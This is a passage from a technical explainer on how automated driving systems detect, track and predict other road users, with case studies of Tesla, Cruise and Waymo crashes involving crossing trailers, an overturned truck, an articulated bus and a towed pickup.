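# Perception failures of automated driving systems around heavy trucks, pedestrians and rare road situations

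## How automated vehicles detect, track and predict other road users

An automated driving system steers and brakes according to a model of its surroundings that its software rebuilds many times a second. The part of the software called perception turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, a size, a speed and a class such as truck or pedestrian. The rest of the system relies on this list, so if an object is missing or has the wrong position or speed, the vehicle can crash even if its sensors recorded the object and its brakes work.

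The best-documented perception failures involve heavy trucks and buses, pedestrians, and road scenes that were rare or absent in training. Some happened in cars whose drivers were responsible for watching the road, and others in vehicles with nobody at the wheel. All of them involved the same few processing steps.

### From raw data to braking

A car might be travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) along a town street when a woman steps off the kerb 40 m ahead. She is 3 m to the side of the car's path and walks towards that path at 1.4 m/s.

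In the first step, detection, a neural network searches the camera image, or the cloud of points from a laser scanner, for regions that look like separate objects. It draws a box around each one and assigns it a confidence score. Classification gives each box a label, such as "pedestrian". Many networks detect and classify objects in one pass.

Tracking links the boxes over time into one object with a history and a velocity. Small errors in position make the velocity hard to estimate. At ten frames a second, the woman moves 14 cm between frames. If the detector misplaces her by 30 cm in one frame, dividing that error by a tenth of a second gives a speed error of 3 m/s, about twice her real walking speed. The tracker therefore has to smooth over several frames, and a new track has a poor velocity estimate or none. If the software fails to match a new box to the existing track, it creates a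 second object with no history and the smoothing starts again.

Prediction estimates where each tracked object will be over the next few seconds. The car will reach the woman's position in about 3 seconds, by which time she will have walked 4.2 m and will be 1.2 m inside its path. If her velocity is wrongly set to zero, the same calculation puts her 3 m outside the path. Prediction also depends on the object's label, because the software predicts different movements for a pedestrian, a cyclist and a parked car. The planning software then picks a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions, and the controller sends the commands to the steering and brakes.

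The engineering body SAE International, whose vocabulary regulators and manufacturers share, uses the term "object and event detection and response" for the whole process from noticing an object to acting on it (*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, 2021). In practice the steps are less distinct than the description above suggests. *All You Need for Object Detection*, a survey by Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), reports that detection networks increasingly track objects over time and predict their next positions, and that some combine several tasks in one model. Combining tasks makes processing more efficient, but it presumably also makes it harder for an investigator to tell which step failed.

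### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

Cameras record light at high resolution and in colour, so they are the best of the three sensors for identifying objects. They do not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from the geometry of the image, as the review *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) notes. Darkness, low sun, raindrops on the lens and the loss of contrast in fog all degrade the image.

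Lidar usually works by timing the return of laser pulses, which gives accurate distances and a three-dimensional outline of objects by day or night. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, which shortens the range and thins out the points, and dirt on the sensor's window blocks them. Lidar also detects dark and mirror-like surfaces poorly and leaves gaps between its scanning layers, according to *AD$^2$* (2026), a paper on attacks against camera-based driving systems. These gaps widen with distance. Two layers separated by 0.4 degrees are 56 cm apart at 80 m, so only three or four layers may hit a standing adult at that range.

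Radar transmits radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz, and measures range, angle and velocity. Darkness hardly affects it, and bad weather affects it much less than it affects the other two sensors. Its resolution is coarse, and how well it detects an object depends on the material. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, while wood is almost transparent to them. Possenti and colleagues also describe ghost targets, which occur when the signal bounces between reflective surfaces and the radar registers an obstacle where none exists. Radar measures velocity directly only along the line between sensor and object, so a trailer crossing the road at a right angle shows almost no motion of its own and looks much like a sign or a bridge in the velocity data.

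Sensor fusion combines these data into one picture of the scene. Engineers can merge the raw measurements, the features that networks extract from them, or each sensor's detections. Fusion helps because the sensors have different weaknesses, but they can't always compensate fully for one another. In fog, the system has to rely mostly on radar, the sensor least able to identify objects. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), summarising research on bad weather, reports that fog reduces camera contrast and makes lidar data sparse, which leaves radar with its coarse geometry. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion methods, adds that radar's low resolution limits detailed classification.

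Fusion also needs precise alignment. If a camera points one degree away from the direction the software assumes, the system will place an object 80 m ahead about 1.4 m to one side of its true position, which is enough to put a pedestrian who is in the road on the kerb. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods that tolerate a degraded sensor can hide the degradation without identifying which sensor is at fault.

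### The detection threshold

A detector gives each candidate object a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the software ignores candidates that score below a threshold the designers choose. With a lower threshold, the software detects more real hazards, but it also mistakes more shadows, reflections and drifting plastic bags for hazards, and the vehicle brakes for some of them.

Developers are under pressure to keep the threshold high because the software has so many chances to be wrong. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If its software reported a solid obstacle in an empty lane in one frame per million, and braked each time, the car would brake for nothing about once every 28 hours. A thousand such cars would together do so 36 times an hour. Braking hard on a clear freeway risks a rear-end collision, and in a car with a human driver, it also leads the driver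 to switch the system off.

So every working system discards some true detections. Designers can ease the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms by requiring more evidence for harsher actions. For example, the vehicle can ease off the accelerator after a weak detection but brake fully only after several frames show the same object. The faster the vehicle is moving, the farther it travels while waiting for those frames.

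SAE International gives an example of an overly cautious error. A driverless vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant, a person elsewhere who advises the vehicle but does not steer it, looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to continue. Such a needless stop causes a short delay on a quiet street but is hazardous in a freeway lane.

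The rule for combining sensor detections also affects the balance between missed hazards and false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a camera detects a hazard 95% of the time and a radar 90% of the time, with independent errors. A system that brakes only when both sensors detect the hazard catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of hazards, while one that brakes when either detects it catches 99.5%. If the sensors' false alarm rates are 1% and 2%, requiring both to agree lowers the combined rate to 0.02%, while braking on either raises it to nearly 3%.

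Tesla used the strict rule in 2019. Its automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision, needed radar and camera to agree first, according to *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US board that investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot regulate. Tesla also told the board that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. When both sensors must agree, one sensor's failure to classify a vehicle is enough to prevent braking.

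### Stopping distance

How early a system must recognise an object depends on how far the vehicle travels before it stops:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between recognition and the brakes taking effect, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the distance covered while braking.

A Tesla was travelling at 69 mph (30.8 m/s) when it drove under a crossing trailer at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. If a car at that speed began braking after a 0.5 s delay and slowed at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, it would travel 30.8 × 0.5 = 15.4 m before braking and 30.8² / (2 × 7) = 67.8 m while braking. It would therefore need about 83 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.7 seconds at constant speed.

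Late recognition is dangerous because a car braking at a steady rate still has half its original speed when only a quarter of its braking distance is left. If the system recognises the obstacle at 60 m instead of 83 m, the car hits it at about 18 m/s (40 mph). Each extra tenth of a second of processing adds 3 m to the stopping distance, so a tracker running at ten frames a second adds 15 m if it waits five more frames. With the original delay, a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s² raises the stopping distance from 83 m to 134 m. Speed matters most because braking distance grows with its square. At half the speed, with the original delay and braking rate, the car needs only 25 m to stop.

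### Why large vehicles and pedestrians are hard

Heavy trucks can be hard to detect despite their size. A semitrailer seen from the side is a long, flat and often blank surface, and at close range neither end may be in view, so the detector has to place a box around an object that is only partly visible. The body also sits high off the ground, and a forward-facing sensor at bumper height can register open road beneath it. The cab and trailer can point in different directions, which a single box with one heading cannot represent. The angle between them determines where the rear will swing, and other vehicles have to infer it from outside. Most commercial trucks do not measure this angle themselves because doing so requires dedicated hardware at the coupling, according to *Hybrid Machine Learning for Articulation Angle Estimation of Truck-Semitrailer Combinations* (2026).

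Pedestrians are small, so at a distance they fill few pixels and return few laser points. Their outline changes with posture, clothing and whatever they carry or push. Parked cars and other pedestrians can also hide them. *Monocular 3D Object Detection Leveraging Accurate Proposals and Shape Reconstruction* (2019) lists occlusion, the hiding of one object behind another, as a common cause of location errors and reports that it often occurs in large groups walking together. Unlike a truck, a person can stop or turn within a step, so predictions based on past movement quickly go out of date. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues name pedestrians crossing in low light, a high-risk situation, among the events that driving datasets rarely capture. Pedestrians have no vehicle body to protect them, so safety researchers class them, along with cyclists and road workers, as vulnerable road users.

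*DEFT* (2021), a paper on tracking, reported scores by class on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, where higher is better. Its method scored 54.6 for cars, 38.9 for pedestrians, 20.4 for trucks and 0.3 for trailers using only the front camera. When the tracker received lidar detections instead, the score rose to 69.5 for pedestrians and 47.2 for trailers. These are research models from several years ago, and the first set of scores relies on a single camera, so the ranking of the classes is more informative than the absolute scores, which are a poor guide to current production systems.

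Researchers disagree about why trailers came last. *DEFT* suggested that the dataset might hold too few examples of some classes to train a camera-based detector. In *SeaBird*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested that idea on KITTI-360, a dataset with one large object for every two cars, and found that leading single-camera detectors still detected the large objects poorly. They attribute this to the loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors during training. They replaced the usual formula, which penalises errors in estimated depth, with one that rewards overlap between the predicted and true shapes as seen from above. This improved detection of large objects on both KITTI-360 and nuScenes. In their simplified mathematical model, the overlap formula works better for a 4 m car once the typical depth error passes 0.3 m, and for a 12 m trailer once it passes 0.1 m. The model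 shows the new formula improving as objects get longer, but doesn't show the old one getting worse, so it supports their solution more firmly than their explanation of the problem. Still, the KITTI-360 result makes it unlikely that collecting more pictures of trailers would solve the whole problem.

### Edge cases, automation levels and design domains

An edge case is a rare object, scene or behaviour that was scarce or absent in training and testing. Some researchers use the term "corner case" or refer to the "long tail" of rare events. Older definitions list examples, while *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines corner cases statistically, by how sparse the training data are around a given observation.

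People often confuse hazards that appear suddenly with objects that a detector has not learned to recognize. A detector may have been trained on thousands of pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars. They are dangerous because the vehicle has little time to react, and the remedy is to drive slowly past parked cars. An animal missing from the training data is a perception problem in the strict sense, and more training images help far more with it than with the pedestrian.

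SAE International's levels of driving automation define who is responsible for catching an object that the system misses. In a Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or FSD Supervised, the software steers and controls speed while a human must watch the road at all times. Under the standard, a Level 2 system has only limited ability to detect and respond to events, and there are some it cannot recognise. A missed truck is therefore a foreseen failure that the driver is expected to catch, but the NTSB has concluded that people monitor automation poorly.

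A Level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving within set conditions without needing a human to take over. If it cannot continue, it has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Remote assistance does not compensate for missed objects, because it begins when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage and requests help, and the vehicle will not request help with an object it has not detected. Any safety case for such a system, meaning the structured argument that it is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to account for missed objects without relying on a driver.

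The levels describe how the manufacturer has designed the roles to be divided between the driver and the system. They do not measure how well a system detects objects, and a Level 4 system can miss an object that a Level 2 system detects. A person using a Level 2 system remains the driver even after they stop watching the road. AEB falls outside the levels because it intervenes only briefly and does not drive the vehicle, although vehicles at any level may have it.

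A system's operational design domain is the combination of roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions for which its makers designed it. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that drives only on a certain military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A narrow domain makes perception easier because the system encounters fewer kinds of objects and scenes.

That benefit depends on the vehicle staying inside the domain. SAE International describes Level 4 systems as designed to monitor and enforce their own limits, but does not expect this of Level 2 systems. Tesla told the NTSB that these limits do not apply to Level 2 systems at all, because the driver decides where to use them. The 2021 standard does not support that reading, because it defines Level 2 as specific to an operational design domain and leaves out only the enforcement. Tesla's manual described Autopilot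 as designed for limited-access highways without cross traffic, yet in 2019 the software let drivers engage it on any road with adequate lane markings, including roads where trucks cross.

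## Cars that drove into trailers: Williston, Delray Beach and Naples

Two Teslas on Florida highways, one in 2016 and one in 2019, each drove under the side of a semitrailer crossing its path. In both cars Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, neither car braked, and both drivers died. These are the best-documented cases of a Level 2 system failing to detect a heavy truck, because the NTSB investigated both crashes and Tesla supplied data from the cars. A Tesla that hit an overturned truck near Naples, Florida, in 2026 looks like a third such failure, but there is little public information about it.

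### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, when an oncoming truck turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The car struck the right side of the truck's refrigerated trailer and went under it, and the impact tore off the car's roof. The trailer's bottom edge was at least 3.5 inches lower than the top of the car's headrests. The car then ran on for about 910 feet (277 m), through two wire fences and into a utility pole. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the airbags deployed only at the pole, about 8 seconds after the car hit the trailer. Passing under the trailer had barely slowed the car, probably too little for its crash sensors to trigger the airbags.

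The truck was in clear view. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness driving behind the truck reported no glare. The road crests 1,132 feet (345 m) before the point of impact, which gave each driver up to 10.4 seconds to see the other. A car traveling at 74 mph needs about 95 m to stop, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking.

According to the car's data, the software did not log the truck as a moving hazard or a stationary object, so it gave no warning and did not brake. Autopilot's adaptive cruise control had registered a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but not in the last 95 seconds.

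TNW's *Deadly crash leads to NHTSA investigation of Tesla Autopilot system* (2016) quotes Tesla's public explanation that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. This is plausible because the sun would have been shining on the side that faced the camera, and a sunlit white surface can be so close to the sky in brightness that a detector finds no edge. But investigators could not check it, because the images they recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event and only Tesla had the software to read the rest of the data. The NTSB also pointed to the system's design, concluding that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

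### Delray Beach, 2019

The second crash happened at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a few minutes before civil twilight, on a stretch of US Highway 441 with no street lighting. This makes the bright sky in the first crash look less important. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling south at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone when a truck came out of a farm driveway on its right. The truck slowed at the stop sign but did not stop, and crossed the highway at about 11 mph. Its trailer had side marker lamps and a strip of red and white reflective tape along the lower edge.

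The times below come from the NTSB, apart from the one marked as an estimate. The distances assume a constant 69 mph.

| Time before impact | Distance from impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 s | 379 m | The driver switches on cruise control at 69 mph |
| 9.9 s | 305 m | The driver switches on Autosteer, which completes Autopilot |
| 7.7 s | 238 m | The car last detects the driver's hands on the wheel |
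| about 4 s | 123 m | Another car passes in front of the truck, which then starts to cross |
| about 2.6 s (estimate) | 80 m | The front of the truck enters the Tesla's path |
| 0 s | 0 m | The Tesla hits the trailer just behind its midpoint |

The trailer's lower edge, 3.6 feet (1.1 m) above the road, passed over the bonnet and cut through the windscreen pillars just below the roof. The car coasted for another 1,680 feet (512 m). Neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered away, and the car had given no collision warning.

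The estimate in the table is based on the truck's speed and the point of impact, about 13 m behind the truck's front bumper. By this estimate, a system that waits until a truck is in its lane has little time to react. If the car had reacted 80 m away, with the same half-second delay and firm braking, it would still have reached the truck's path at about 15 mph, but nearly all of the trailer would have passed by then. If it had reacted one second earlier, it could have stopped completely, but the software would have had to predict from the truck's movement at the stop sign that the truck was going to cross.

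Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed its forward collision warning or its AEB to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. It also said that the camera system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" and that no camera detection ever matched the radar data, a match that AEB required.

If the first explanation is complete, AEB would not have braked even if the camera had tracked the truck perfectly, so the mismatch made no difference to that function. The second explanation matters more for Autopilot's cruise control, which also used the camera and radar to find vehicles ahead and could slow the car without AEB. It is unclear from Tesla's account whether cruise control would have slowed for a crossing truck that both sensors had detected.

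### Why radar software discounts stationary and crossing objects

The radar probably received a strong echo from the metal trailer. The difficulty is in deciding what the echo means, because radar measures speed from the Doppler effect, a shift in the frequency of the returning wave that reveals only motion towards or away from the sensor. For a car driving forward at speed v, *RaMOD* (2026), a paper on detecting moving objects from raw radar data, gives the speed of anything fixed to the ground as approximately

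v_r = −v cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the object and the direction straight ahead, and the minus sign means the distance is shrinking. Straight ahead, cos θ is 1, so a parked car, a bridge and a road sign all show the speed of the approaching car. Software can calculate the speed that a fixed object would show at each angle and treat whatever matches as stationary. *RadarTrack* (2025), which describes a way to measure a vehicle's own speed by radar, separates fixed from moving objects this way.

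A crossing truck can look almost like a fixed object to radar. If it approaches the car's path from the side at speed u, its motion adds only u sin θ to the closing speed. At Delray Beach u was 4.9 m/s (11 mph). With the front of the truck 80 m ahead and 5 m to the side, θ is 3.6 degrees, so the truck's motion adds 0.3 m/s to a closing speed of nearly 31 m/s. For the part of the trailer directly in front of the car, it adds nothing. A truck moving at 11 mph in the same lane and direction as the Tesla would have differed from a fixed object by the full 4.9 m/s. *RadarTrack* notes that even fixed objects don't fit the formula exactly, because of noise and limited resolution. The software therefore has to allow a margin, and a difference of 0.3 m/s can easily fall inside it. The NTSB's report gives no radar measurements, so this explanation of why the radar data did not help is likely but unconfirmed.

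Most stationary radar echoes on a highway come from things the car will never hit, so the software has good reason to treat a stationary object as a possible false alarm. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) describes bridges and sign gantries as a known source of false alarms. In test data that the company comma.ai recorded, overhead structures triggered AEB in two of the ten cases where it braked without the driver. Guard rails and concrete barriers cause false detections that persist from one measurement to the next, so waiting for more measurements does not remove them. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021), a study of false radar detections, left out stationary ones on the grounds that nobody can tell them from reflections off the road surface.

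The 2015 Model S was designed to respond to stopped vehicles in its own lane, and in track tests its AEB avoided most rear-end collisions. CleanTechnica's *The "False Positive" Conundrum* (2018) therefore overstates slightly when it says that manufacturers programmed cars to ignore stationary objects, including vehicles. The car discounted a stationary radar echo until the camera confirmed it, and the camera sometimes did not confirm it in time. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot was following a vehicle that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla accelerated and hit the fire truck at about 31 mph, according to the NTSB. The weakness was not limited to Tesla. Carrier Management reported one researcher's observation that driver-assistance systems often failed to respond to lines of stopped traffic on highways.

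Tesla knew about the problem and announced a remedy four months after Williston. In a post reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, the company explained that a discarded soda can with its hollow end towards the car can look like a large obstacle on radar. A car can also appear to be on a collision course with an overhead sign on a rise until it is too late to brake. Tesla planned to have its cars record where drivers passed safely under or beside such objects, and to list the harmless ones by location. The cars would then brake for other radar obstacles "even if the camera doesn't notice the object ahead", gently at first and with full force once a collision was about 99.99% certain.

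In principle, this plan would have dealt with a crossing trailer, because a trailer would not be on a list of fixed objects. Yet Tesla told the NTSB that the car at Delray Beach, built two years later, still needed both sensors to agree before AEB would act. The NTSB did not explain in its report what happened to the plan.

### What the agreement rule costs

The agreement rule discards more real obstacles when the sensors are weaker. If a camera detects 90% of obstacles, a radar detects 80%, and their errors are independent, both will detect only 72%. Requiring agreement therefore raises the share of missed obstacles from 10% with the camera alone to 28%. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 1% of clear cases, requiring agreement cuts that rate to 0.01%.

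This tradeoff may be sensible for a function that backs up a human driver, because the driver ought to catch the obstacles it misses, while nobody can undo a sudden stop in front of a following truck. The tradeoff gets worse once the driver has begun to rely on the system.

An average detection rate can also be much higher than the rate for crossing trailers. The camera has trouble with a crossing trailer because of its blank side and unusual outline, and the radar has trouble because of its direction of travel. If the camera detected 40% of such trailers and the radar 10%, the joint rate would be 4%, even in a system that detects 72% of obstacles overall. Intermittent tracking lowers the chance of confirming an object further. If the software requires three matches in a row and each has an independent 72% chance, it gets them at the first attempt only 37% of the time. These figures are invented,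 and real errors in successive frames are seldom independent, but they show how a camera that loses and regains a truck can leave the system with no confirmed object.

### The dispute over responsibility

The NTSB gave the probable cause of both crashes as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. After Williston, it cited as a contributing factor a design that let the driver disengage for long periods and use Autopilot in ways the manual warned against. After Delray Beach, it added Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. It also faulted the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for having no way to check that manufacturers set such limits.

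Tesla's manual said Autopilot was intended for limited-access roads, and neither highway was one. The five miles around the Delray Beach crash had 34 side roads and driveways. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to add safeguards that restrict Level 2 systems to their operational design domain, and to find a better way of telling whether the driver is paying attention. The other five replied with their plans. By January 2020 Tesla had sent no official response, although it had shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before getting a warning.

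Tesla held that the driver decides where the system is suitable and must stay alert. After the Williston crash it said that Autopilot "is not perfect and still requires the driver to remain alert", according to WRAL TechWire. It later told the NTSB that drivers could use Autopilot safely on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive and ready to take control. This position has some merit, because the NTSB itself found that an attentive driver at Delray Beach would have seen the truck in time, and a truck that pulls out without stopping endangers every car on the road.

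The system arguably did little to keep the driver attentive. During the Williston trip, Autopilot was active for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a visual warning seven times and followed it with a chime six times, and each time the driver cleared the warning by briefly touching the wheel. The NTSB also considered steering-wheel torque a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

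The Delray Beach driver died before the car's first warning was due. At 69 mph, the warning came after about 25 seconds without hands on the wheel, and he had gone 7.7 seconds. Even the 15-second limit that a United Nations body had adopted for lane-keeping systems would have been too long. The NTSB had asked manufacturers for two safeguards. Stricter hand detection would probably have changed nothing at Delray Beach, but a restriction by road type would have kept Autosteer off on that highway. Tesla's cars already had the map data to apply such a restriction. At Williston, for example, the software classed US 27A as a "preferred" road and allowed speeds of up to 90 mph on it.

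NHTSA opened a defect investigation after the Williston crash and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. It had asked a dozen manufacturers about their AEB systems, and none claimed that its system was designed to brake for crossing vehicles. On the test track, neither a Tesla Model S nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to them. By this reasoning, a system that wasn't designed to detect crossing trucks is not defective when it misses one. The NTSB instead asked whether such a system should be available on roads where trucks cross. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to develop a method for verifying design-domain limits and would use its powers if it found a defect trend or a system that did not perform as designed. The NTSB classed the reply as unacceptable, but it has no power to compel NHTSA or Tesla to act.

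Regulators and courts have since moved some way towards the NTSB's view. In December 2023 Tesla recalled its US cars equipped with Autopilot to update their software, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame for another 2019 Autopilot crash, in which a Model S ran a stop sign in the Florida Keys and killed a young woman standing beside a parked car. According to Hindustan Times' *Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal autopilot crash*, the driver had been looking for a dropped phone and had overridden the cruise control with the accelerator. The jury held him mainly responsible. Tesla had argued that he was entirely at fault and said it would appeal.

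The NTSB also supported having trucks and cars broadcast their position and speed by radio, which can warn a car of a crossing trailer that its own sensors have missed. It cited a simulation study which estimated that equipping both vehicles would prevent 19% to 35% of straight crossing-path collisions at intersections. NHTSA proposed a rule for this equipment in early 2017, but the rule left out heavy trucks.

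### The overturned truck near Naples, 2026

Shortly before 4 a.m. on 31 May 2026, a box truck drifted off Interstate 75 near Naples, veered back and overturned across the centre and outside lanes. A passing driver stopped to help. A Tesla then hit the truck's underside and the man who had stopped, according to WGCU's *Three Naples men fatally hurt in I-75 crash Sunday* (2026). That man and two passengers in the Tesla died, and the Tesla's driver and another passenger were seriously injured.

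Tesla told NHTSA that the car was a 2023 Model 3, gave its speed as 71 mph and listed the automation as "Verified Engaged". The speed may have been recorded some time before the impact. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*, relaying an article by Electrek, adds that Tesla withheld the software version and the description of the crash as confidential business information. The public therefore can't tell whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system.

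The status "Verified Engaged" is less informative than it seems. Manufacturers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, and at 71 mph a car covers almost a kilometre in that time. The status also appears in reports of very different events, including one that Electrek matched to an Arizona crash in which the Tesla had been standing still in a freeway lane. A Tesla hit a traffic-light pole in another fatal crash in Naples on 30 September 2026, and UA.News points out in its coverage that engagement data alone do not establish whether the system caused the collision. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also question how much the public can learn from redacted records.

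No published evidence shows what the car near Naples detected, whether it or the driver braked, or whether the system was still on at impact. A perception failure is plausible because the overturned truck was stationary, it was dark, and few training images show the axles and frame rails on a truck's underside. Unlike the two earlier crashes, this one happened on a limited-access highway, Interstate 75, so a rule confining Autopilot to such roads would not have prevented its use there.

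### What the removal of radar changes

In 2021 Tesla began building new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America without radar, relying on cameras alone. The 2023 Model 3 in the crash near Naples would have been built after that change, although the published details of Tesla's report do not mention the car's sensors.

Without radar, the software no longer has to tell trailers from overhead signs by their Doppler speed. It also no longer needs radar to confirm what the camera detects, so a camera detection alone can lead to braking. This change removes one of the two faults that Tesla described after Delray Beach. The camera system there had also failed to track the truck consistently, and that fault remains possible. A car with only cameras has no second kind of sensor to fall back on, which matters most in poor visibility, and NHTSA has been investigating how FSD performs in those conditions.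 Designers still have to balance missed obstacles against false alarms, but they now do so by setting the camera's detection threshold.

Track tests with crossing and overturned trucks, or the crash descriptions that Tesla has withheld, could show whether its newer cars detect such trucks more reliably. If the Naples record showed that the software had detected the truck with low confidence and rejected the detection, the confidence threshold would be the likely cause. If it showed no detection, the cause might be the training data or the camera's performance in the dark.

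## Vehicles that bend or travel backwards: an articulated bus and a towed pickup

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. That December, two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. All three cars were running Level 4 systems. They had detected the vehicle ahead, unlike the Teslas that drove under trailers, but their software wrongly predicted how it would move. The crashes happened at low speed and injured nobody, and both companies explained part of what went wrong in their recall filings.

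### One box with one heading

Tracking software commonly represents a vehicle as a rigid box. Xu, Kingston and Djuric, in *Improved Tracking of Articulated Vehicles in Self-Driving Applications Using Phantom Observations* (2023), describe a version that uses twelve numbers: three each for position, orientation and size, and one each for speed, acceleration and the curvature of the path. The software assumes that the box moves in the direction it points. This works well for cars, whose wheels roll forwards and barely slide sideways. If a car moves at speed v and points at an angle θ to the lane, the software can predict that the car will travel vt cos θ along the lane and vt sin θ across it in t seconds.

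A single box works badly for a vehicle whose two parts point in different directions. Suppose a tractor turns steadily, with its rear axle tracing a circle of 20 m radius. The trailer attaches above that axle, and its own wheels are 12 m further back. Because those wheels don't slide sideways, the trailer always lies at a right angle to the line from its axle to the centre of the circle. The centre, the hitch and the trailer axle therefore form a right-angled triangle, which gives the radius of the trailer's path:

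√(20² − 12²) = 16 m

The trailer's wheels run 4 m inside the tractor's path, slightly more than a typical US lane width. The trailer is angled 37 degrees from the tractor, and its axle moves at 4 m/s when the tractor's moves at 5 m/s. At a street corner the trailer cuts in somewhat less, because the tractor straightens before the trailer reaches a steady angle.

If the software applies the tractor's heading and path to the whole vehicle, it will predict free space on the inside of the bend, where the trailer is about to pass and a cyclist may be waiting. Stretching the box to enclose both parts makes the software treat empty road as occupied. Bosse, Dobrev and Sheng (2021) point out in *Modeling articulated objects*, a patent held by the robotaxi company Zoox, that much of such a box can be empty. For example, a 6 m tractor at a right angle to a 14 m trailer, both 2.5 m wide, covers at most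 50 m² of a box of at least 84 m².

Xu and his co-authors, who worked at the driverless-truck developer Aurora, measured the effect on about 100,000 labelled samples of large vehicles from Texas. For trailers turning in front of their truck, a single box had 3.74 times the location error and 6.62 times the orientation error of two boxes tracked separately. For trailers passing their truck, with both parts nearly in line, the single box was about as accurate as two boxes, or more accurate. A developer that tests mainly on straight roads could therefore easily miss the problem.

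### The bus on Haight Street

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had moved beyond representing a vehicle as a single box. On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out from a stop and then stopped in front of a Cruise car. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Claims Journal (2023), citing a California filing, gives the location as Haight Street.

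At first the car's sensors detected both sections of the bus. The software recognised that the bus could bend, so it modelled the sections as connected and predicted that the rear would follow the path of the front, which is a sensible way to predict a turning bus. But as the bus moved into the lane, its rear completely hid the front. The software kept predicting that the front was moving forwards, and a few seconds later the bus slowed. The sensors could still detect the rear, but the software based its prediction for the rear on the hidden front section.

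Such an error grows quickly. If a bus moving at 6 m/s slows by 1.5 m/s every second, it travels 9 m in the first two seconds and stops after four, having covered 12 m. A prediction that it will keep its speed overestimates the distance by 3 m after two seconds and 12 m after four. The car may have needed only about 1.4 m more to stop, assuming the bus had already stopped at impact and the car was braking firmly, at 7 m/s². A car travelling at 20 mph covers that distance in 0.16 s.

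The two sections of the bus are connected and can't move at very different speeds, so when the rear slowed, the front must have been slowing too. Software that accounted for this correctly should have avoided the mistake. Cruise's software seems to have used the front to predict the rear but made little or no use of the rear to correct its estimate of the front. This is an inference from Cruise's description, because the company has not published the underlying data. With a simpler tracker that treated the rear section as a separate vehicle, the car would probably have braked sooner.

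Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) traces the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023. The recall covered 300 vehicles, all of which Cruise updated on 25 March, two days after the crash. Cruise called the problem exceptionally rare, citing its simulations and more than a million driverless miles without another such collision. The mileage is weaker evidence than it appears, because it includes all of Cruise's driverless operation and the fault was introduced only ten weeks before the crash.

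The circumstances were also fairly ordinary. Buses often brake soon after leaving a stop, and Cruise itself called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". The company argued that the collision also depended on the exact positions of the vehicles, the car's speed and the moment the bus slowed, and noted that its cars met such buses every day. It presented the recall as a sign of its safety culture, and about six months later one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in the same city.

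### The pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck was driving straight along a centre turn lane in Phoenix, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup trailed at an angle and stuck out partly into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty and hit the pickup at low relative speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) and *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

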